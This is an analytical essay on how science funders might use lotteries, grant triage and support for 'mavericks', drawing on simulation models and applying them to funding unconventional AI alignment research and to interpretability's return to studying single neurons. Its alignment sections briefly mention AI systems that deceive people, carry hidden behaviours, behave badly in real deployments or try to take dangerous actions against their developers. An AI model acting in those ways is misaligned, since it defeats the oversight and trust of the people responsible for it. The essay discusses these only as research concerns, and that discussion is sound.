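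When all newcomers came from outside, Sakamoto got much the same result as Avin. The community did best when 60–80% of the money was awarded by competition, and it hardly mattered whether the rest was given out by lottery or in equal shares. When no newcomers came from outside, equal shares did better than a lottery except in the very short run. In that case, adding a lottery to competition only reduced what the community found, while adding equal shares gave the best long-run results when just 20–40% of the money was awarded by competition. The two methods did about equally well once more than 20% of newcomers came from outside.

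The reason is how long people can survive on poor ground. Let α be the probability that a scientist without competitive funding does no research in a given round. With n recipients of non-competitive money among 20 scientists, and a total of M units to share between them,

α = (1 − n/20) + (n/20) · e<sup>−M/n</sup>.

The expected number of rounds before the scientist drops out is (1 + α) ÷ α<sup>2</sup>.

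Suppose 40% of the money is awarded by competition, which leaves M = 30. A scientist on worthless ground then lasts about three rounds if the lottery has five winners (α = 0.75), but about 25 rounds if everyone gets an equal share (α = 0.22). Twenty-five rounds is often long enough to reach a hill. Under the lottery, most scientists in neglected areas disappear before they find anything, and if their replacements come from existing laboratories, those areas stay empty.

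Sakamoto's comparison is somewhat unfavourable to lotteries. The draw is repeated every round, so winning secures funding for only one round, while a real grant lasts for years. Equal shares also have an unrealistic advantage, because in the model a scientist with half the money does half the research, whereas Sakamoto acknowledges that very small grants may pay for no research at all. In addition, significance on the map only falls, and no new hills appear, although new hills were the earlier paper's explanation for the lottery's lead. Together, the two models are good grounds for reserving some money for work that would not win a competition, but they don't settle whether a lottery is the best way to distribute it.

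Data could narrow the disagreement, since publication records show how far newcomers start from existing work. Harnagel's *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019) argues for keeping models simple but taking some of their settings from real communities, to make them more useful for policy. Its example is a landscape model of funding that uses publication data and studies of peer review. Such data can improve a model's assumptions about how researchers spread out and how reliably reviewers score proposals. But the case for lotteries depends on the height of the unexplored parts of the landscape, which publication records don't show.

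### Funding mavericks, or only not excluding them

A funder who wants more unorthodox work can seek it out and fund it. Thoma's suggestion of special rewards for explorers would require this, and the funder would have to recognise the right people or proposals. This is difficult because, as the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1962, the more original a project is, the harder it is to tell whether it is plausible. Polanyi accepted that peer review would reject some good original work in order to keep out cranks. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues instead that losing a rare major discovery is much worse than funding some projects that lead nowhere, and recommends choosing at random.

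A special fund for mavericks would also change how people apply. Brezis (2007), in *Focal randomisation*, points out that applicants don't know who their referees will be, so a middle-of-the-road proposal is safer. If the fund rewarded boldness, applicants would have a reason to make conventional projects sound bold, and reviewers would have to distinguish them from projects that really were.

A lottery among acceptable proposals avoids that problem, since reviewers only have to decide whether a project is good enough. But it doesn't favour mavericks. Suppose that 100 proposals are acceptable, 10 of them are unorthodox, and there is money for 20. Each proposal has a one-in-five chance, so the lottery will fund two unorthodox projects on average. If only three are unorthodox, there is about an even chance that it funds none of them. A lottery can remove a bias against unusual work among the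 proposals in the draw, but it can't make up for a shortage of unusual applicants. It might encourage more of them to apply over time, but neither Avin nor Sakamoto modelled this.

A lottery's effect depends on which proposals enter it. In Fang and Casadevall's *Research Funding* (2016), reviewers first identify the meritorious applications and a computer then picks among them at random. If there is money for 10% of applications, they expect the pool to contain the top 20–30%. Their lottery would therefore choose only among proposals that reviewers already like, whereas Avin's lottery excludes nobody and triage reserves half the grants for proposals that reviewers cannot judge.

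This difference could matter a lot. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) cites the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, which found that unfamiliar proposals got lower scores, not more variable ones. If that is typical, many of them will fall below the threshold and never enter the draw. A funder who wants the benefits that Avin simulated would have to set a low threshold, or ask reviewers only whether the project is feasible and free of serious errors.

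### Objections to lotteries

One objection to lotteries is that they will fund mediocre research when the funder could have picked something better. The strength of this objection depends on how well reviewers can pick. Graves and colleagues (2011) studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder, each scored by a panel of seven, nine or eleven people. They randomly resampled each panel's scores to see how the average might have changed with different reviewers. About 9% of the proposals scored high enough for a grant in every sample, 61% never did, and the other 29% did in some samples but not in others.

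These figures support a lottery only for the middle group, and even there they don't show that the proposals are equally good. A proposal that wins with most sets of scores is probably better than one that rarely wins, and an even draw ignores that information. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, a blog post on lotteries, concludes from existing research that peer review predicts later impact substantially better than chance, especially for the most influential papers. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a bias. Funding the clear winners directly, rejecting the clear failures and drawing lots for the rest is a reasonable answer to both problems, provided that reviewers don't reject proposals for being unfamiliar.

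Interrupted funding is a more serious objection to lotteries than their supporters have tended to think. A group that loses a draw may lose trained staff, equipment and the chance to follow up a late discovery, and talented people may avoid such an insecure career. *Funding Science by Lottery* treats these as technical problems that good institutional design may solve. In Sakamoto's simulations, however, rapid turnover is the main reason the lottery does badly. Longer grants or a small guaranteed income would help, and a funder could limit the lottery to part of its budget.

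Supporters also expect lotteries to save time. According to Avin, applicants to the same Australian funder spent an estimated 550 working years writing proposals for one round in 2012, based on a survey of applicants. That time was worth about 14% of the funder's budget. A new proposal took 38 days on average, and ten extra days of work raised the chance of success by 2.8% at most. A short form followed by a draw should take much less effort. But according to Sakamoto, a survey of lottery applicants, Liu and colleagues' *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), found that preparation time did not change after a lottery was introduced. Funders may therefore have to shorten the application itself to save time.

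Finally, a lottery may make a funder look as if it doesn't know what it is doing. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) calls it a valid concern that giving peer review less weight could damage public trust and frustrate researchers who want merit to decide. It reports that several large funders, including the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council, had explored partial lotteries but not adopted them. Supporters of lotteries usually reply that luck already plays a part in many panel decisions, and that a draw at least makes this explicit.

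### What the trials have measured

Some smaller programmes have introduced lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand launched its Explorer Grants in 2013, and *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) describes two more schemes that added a draw in 2017. All three aim to encourage novel ideas. In one of the three, the Volkswagen Foundation's *Experiment!* programme in Germany, a jury read anonymous proposals, rejected the weak ones and chose its favourites. The other good proposals had a second chance in a lottery (*To fund or not to fund?*, 2017).

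The most relevant evidence on results so far comes from the 1000 Ideas programme of Austria's national science fund, the FWF. The programme supports unconventional projects with uncertain outcomes, and draws lots among proposals that meet a quality threshold. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* reports that citations varied significantly more among the programme's projects than among those with conventional FWF grants.

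One would expect a wider spread if the programme supports riskier work. But the spread doesn't show that the projects did better on average, or that the best of them beat the best conventional ones. The lottery may not be the cause, because a programme that asks for unconventional ideas will attract different proposals however it chooses among them. To separate the two effects, the FWF would have to use a lottery for some of the programme's proposals and a panel's ranking for others.

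The evaluation did not measure discovery in the sense of the landscape models either. Citations show how much attention a result received, which may have little to do with its significance, and they give no information about the projects that lost the draw. Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants on whether they found a lottery acceptable, which is useful to know but also does not measure discovery.

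Because chance decides who wins a lottery, a funder can estimate a grant's effect more reliably by following winners and losers from the same draw. That comparison would not show whether a lottery selects better projects than a panel. *Experiment!* comes closer to testing this, because its jury favourites and lottery winners came from the same pool. If the favourites did no better than the lottery winners, the jury's ranking added little. If the lottery winners included more work in areas the jury knew less well, that would be some evidence for Avin's mechanism. Either test would need many projects and probably a decade or more, because a few rare successes could decide the outcome.

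## What follows for funding contrarian alignment agendas

AI alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems follow human intentions, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Many worry that methods that work on today's systems will fail on more capable ones.

### Who pays for alignment research

The largest group of alignment researchers probably works inside AI companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of the field's research agendas, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", adjusting a model's behaviour through further training. But safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it compares.

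Outside the companies, one of the main funders is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its 2025 call for technical safety research offered roughly $40 million across 21 areas, and more if the applications were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki. One category, "Alternative Approaches", covers novel alignment agendas that have some bearing on large language models, according to the grant directory Granted AI. Applicants start with a 300-word expression of interest. Its staff also look for ideas themselves. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement with the team that includes rating possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and pitching neglected work to people who might do it.

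The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, charities and companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Projects must address one of two questions in AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, invited proposals in 2026 for projects of one to three years, with some grants above $5 million, according to its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

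Coefficient Giving and AISI already invite unusual ideas, so anyone who wants a special fund for contrarians has to show that these invitations fall short. They may well fall short at the selection stage. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the process is biased against unfamiliar ideas, most of the harm probably occurs during shortlisting, when assessors consider feasibility and team capability as well as innovation. A lottery among the shortlisted applicants would not help the 700 or so already rejected.

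The projects that AISI highlights are unusual mainly in their subject matter. The non-profit LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system that judges hypotheses and has as little agency as possible. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying economic theory about rules, incentives and information to AI systems. These grants spread effort over more approaches without requiring AISI to find people with a maverick's temperament.

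### The case for contrarian work

Some alignment agendas have very few people working on them. Arb Research estimates that 100–200 full-time equivalents work on reverse-engineering neural networks, but only 1–10 work on how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour. These figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry.

The company AE Studio deliberately looks for overlooked ideas. Arb Research describes the company's "Neglected Approaches" agenda as a self-funded effort by about 15 people, who build prototypes and work with theorists who need engineers. The team prefers methods with a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safer, so a negative tax means the safer system is also more capable. Developers would have a commercial reason to adopt such a method even if nobody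 required them to.

The best argument for contrarian work is that mainstream projects may all fail for the same reason. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that deceiving people will be hard for models without practice. If an assumption like this is false, hundreds of people could be working on methods that all fail.

In an invented example, the mainstream's assumptions have a 70% chance of being true. If they are true, each mainstream project has an independent 20% chance of success. If they aren't, every mainstream project fails. A contrarian project has a 5% chance of success either way. The table shows how much one more project adds to the chance that at least one succeeds.

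| Mainstream projects already funded | Adding a mainstream project | Adding a contrarian project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.5 percentage points | 1.9 percentage points |

A mainstream project has a 14% chance of succeeding by itself, compared with 5% for a contrarian one. But once there are ten mainstream projects, a contrarian one increases the chance of at least one success by more than another mainstream one would, because it might work when all the others fail. This is a reason to spread effort across agendas, but it doesn't support mixing research strategies.

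The philosopher Adrian Currie argues that research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) needs creativity, that science currently gives people little incentive to be creative, and that a field's incentives should suit its own situation. The simulations support the last point, because their best search strategy changes with the landscape. But they can't show whether alignment researchers are less creative than they should be.

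### The case against it

Researchers may neglect an idea because capable people have looked at it and found it unpromising. If the contrarian project in the example above had a 0.5% chance of success instead of 5%, an eleventh mainstream project would add eight times as much as the contrarian one. A funder can easily mistake a 0.5% chance for a 5% chance, especially when few people know the area well enough to correct the estimate. This is why Coefficient Giving's other two criteria, importance and tractability, matter so much.

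Skilled people may also be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's offer to spend more if it received enough good applications suggests that it was short of them. AISI's 800 applications may be evidence against such a shortage, though the total doesn't show how many of the rejected ones were good. In a UK government press release, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time". If skilled people are the bottleneck, the main drawback of a contrarian project is the loss of the work its staff would otherwise have done. This matters less for economists or mathematicians who come from outside the field, since they are not leaving another alignment project.

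Another objection is that technical alignment research may not be the most neglected part of AI safety. In a review of gaps in the field, Michael Dickens prioritized policy advocacy over technical research, mainly because advocacy is much more neglected. Technical research is also more varied than the work of its largest teams suggests. Arb Research lists work on the brain circuits behind human social instincts, on mathematical theories of agents, and on deriving an AI's values from a kind of social contract. Many unusual agendas already have somebody working on them, so a funder may do best to ask which ones deserve a second or third team.

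Time may also be short. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand the mechanisms inside AI models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why models have behaved badly in real systems.

These objections are stronger against a quota for contrarians than against spreading effort across different approaches. A funder can drop the least promising ideas, recruit from outside the field and still fund work that rests on more than one set of assumptions.

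### Fitting the model to the field

The landscape models can only inform this decision if their parts correspond to something in alignment research. Some parts fit much better than others.

| Part of the model | Counterpart in alignment research | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | A question about AI systems, with the tools, test models and theory for studying it | Well for one project, but an agenda such as interpretability is a whole region |
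| Significance | How much the results would reduce the risk from AI | Poorly, because researchers disagree about what would reduce it |
| Visible results | Papers, blog posts and published code | Partly, because companies keep some work private and people often don't report failures |
| Cost | Salaries, computing power and the time of experienced researchers | Absent from the 2009 model, and very uneven between projects |
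| Range of movement | How far researchers can move from their previous work in one project | Unknown, but probably more than one small step |

The disagreement about significance is mostly about facts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If alignment is easy, iterative methods may be close to the highest peak. If it is very hard, they may be on a low hill, and some theoretical agenda that looks useless today may be far higher.

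In Michelini and Osorio's model, diverse standards helped only where several goals were legitimate. Alignment researchers do have some legitimately different goals, such as preventing misuse and preventing loss of control. But people who disagree about whether a method will work on a more capable system can't all be right. A funder who is unsure can still hedge between their views, but the result about diverse standards doesn't support doing so.

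Researchers' ability to move between approaches is more encouraging. Thoma's mix of explorers and extractors helped only when agents could learn about and reach distant approaches. Most published alignment research is free to read online, so learning about a distant approach is fairly easy. Switching to one is probably harder, since an expert in training methods would have to build new expertise to work on agent theory.

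### Where the fit fails

An agent in an epistemic landscape model learns exactly how high it stands, but alignment researchers often don't know whether they have made progress. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that evaluators test models with a fraction of the computing power available in real use, and that on some benchmarks the models have overtaken the experts who grade them. If scores are this unreliable, Thoma's extractors may crowd around a result that only looks good, and adding more explorers would not fix that.

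The 2009 model also fails to account for harm, since its worst approaches are worth zero. Some alignment research could make AI systems more capable before anyone knows how to control them. AE Studio deliberately looks for methods that improve both alignment and capabilities. One AISI grant, to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, supports a training method that could make models more predictable. They will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. Whether such work is good on balance depends on how much it advances alignment and how much it advances capabilities. Under a measure like coverage, a harmful approach would count as a gain.

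Independent exploration makes this problem worse. Suppose 20 teams each consider a dangerous approach, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one team goes ahead is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

A funder who backs many independent teams therefore needs some way to stop a project that most of them consider dangerous.

The simulations also have no deadline beyond the number of rounds the modeller chooses, and that number can decide the ranking. Wu's slower copiers, Pöyhönen's mixed communities and Michelini and Osorio's diverse ones all needed time to overtake their competitors. Suppose a conventional project has a 10% chance of a useful result after one year, and an unconventional one has a 20% chance of an equally useful result after five. If there is a constant chance *h* each year that it becomes too late, the unconventional project is the better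 bet only when

0.2(1 − h)<sup>5</sup> > 0.1(1 − h),

which means that *h* must be below about 16%. People who expect dangerous systems within two or three years would fund the conventional project, and people who expect them in 20 years would not. They can agree on everything else about the two projects.

AI systems are making it cheaper to try an approach. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used AI agents to run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them, which would have taken people far too long. The cost argument for followers works only if mavericks are at least two or three times as expensive as followers, and the gap may shrink below that if AI agents can do much of the background work that mavericks can't borrow from colleagues. But running more experiments also gives people more results to check, so the measurement problem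 may become the main limit on progress.

### How researchers returned to neurons

A recent reversal in interpretability is a useful test of the maverick rule. A neuron in a language model is a unit that outputs one number for each piece of text. Early researchers hoped each neuron would represent one recognisable concept, and in some networks many seemed to.

Researchers then found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". In the same work, the median neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts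 than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split a model's activity into cleaner "features".

Not everyone stopped studying neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of papers from 2021 onwards that continued this work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, meaning that explaining the model's behaviour takes no more neurons than features.

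Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes the boldest argument for returning. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023.

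Cammarata gives several reasons for the change:

- **Different networks.** Cammarata retrained the image model that had caused much of the original trouble, with a better architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret before, and now 99–100% were.
- **Better tools.** Cammarata thinks that weak tools made the late layers of that image model look more incoherent than they were. An imperfect tool can still mislead. One that judged context only by the preceding text reported unrelated jobs for a *Titanic* neuron, which was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".
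- **A misreading.** In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. This became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks it was ordinary composition, because no later neurons recover the car from that combination.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by measuring what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

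The matter isn't settled. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. This could make the behaviour of large models laborious to explain, but it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main function.

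It is also unclear how much the return to neurons will help safety. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons in open models usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Even if neurons are the right unit of explanation, they may be only moderately useful before a deadline.

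### Would a maverick have gone back?

Imagine a researcher in 2024 who works on sparse autoencoders. The study of single neurons is a neighbouring approach, which others have already tried with poor results. The search rules would lead to these decisions:

| Rule | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Maverick | Tries a neighbouring approach that nobody has tried |
| Follower | Ignores neurons, because their recorded value is lower |
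| Explorer | Moves away from the areas where others have worked |
| Extractor | Tries something new next to the best known result |
| Lone searcher | Might come across neurons again, but only by chance |

A maverick would return to neurons only in special circumstances. If all the neighbouring approaches were already marked, it could move to one with a higher value, but neurons had a low recorded value. It would also step back if its latest move had made things worse, but in 2023 researchers considered sparse autoencoders an improvement. The maverick rule therefore leads away from neurons, and the simulation would count a return to them as a wasted move.

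Arguably, this was not a return, because an approach includes its instruments and methods, so studying neurons in 2026 with new tools is a different point on the landscape from studying them in 2023. A maverick could then move there, but only by chance, since it picks at random among up to eight untried neighbours. The researchers who went back had specific reasons to suspect that the earlier tools and measurements were at fault, and agents in these models cannot have such reasons.

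Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap were revivers, who return to an approach that others gave up, and they did not come from the fringes of the field. Cammarata had helped to establish the original view. Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic, which had argued against neurons in 2023. A fund that looked for outsiders who avoid popular approaches would probably have missed all three.

One successful return to an abandoned idea doesn't show that such returns are usually worthwhile, because people write about the ideas that came back and rarely about those that failed again. But neurons were a good candidate for a second look, because people once had good reasons to believe in them and the tools and networks had since changed. To find other candidates, a funder would need records of which tools and thresholds earlier researchers used and why they gave up. Paying researchers to write these down would be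 cheap.

### What a funder can infer

The table sets out some tempting conclusions and how far the simulations support them.

| Inference | Do the models support it? | Conditions | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund a fixed share of mavericks | No. The best share changes with the search rules, the landscape and the time available. | A particular share is best only for particular settings. | How far alignment researchers can move, and whether funders can recognise a productive maverick |
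| Contrarians make the mainstream more productive | Not for followers in the corrected 2009 model, but yes for Thoma's extractors. | Mainstream researchers hear about distant results, can move towards them and build on them instead of repeating them. | Cases in which mainstream teams used contrarian results, and how often this happens |
| Spread effort across approaches | Often. This has the best support, and it doesn't require a mix of strategies. | Several approaches could work, crowding brings diminishing returns, and there is enough time. | Which projects rely on the same assumptions, and which could cause harm |
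| Make unusual results easy to find and build on | Partly. Sharing helps extractors and people with different goals, but it can also cause herding. | People check whether a result suits their work, don't all copy the current best, and can publish it safely. | Whether researchers use such results, including reports of failure |
| Pay people to retry abandoned approaches | The models don't test this, because none has agents who choose which failures to revisit. | There were good reasons to try the approach, and the cause of the failure has changed. | How often second attempts succeed, counting those that nobody published |
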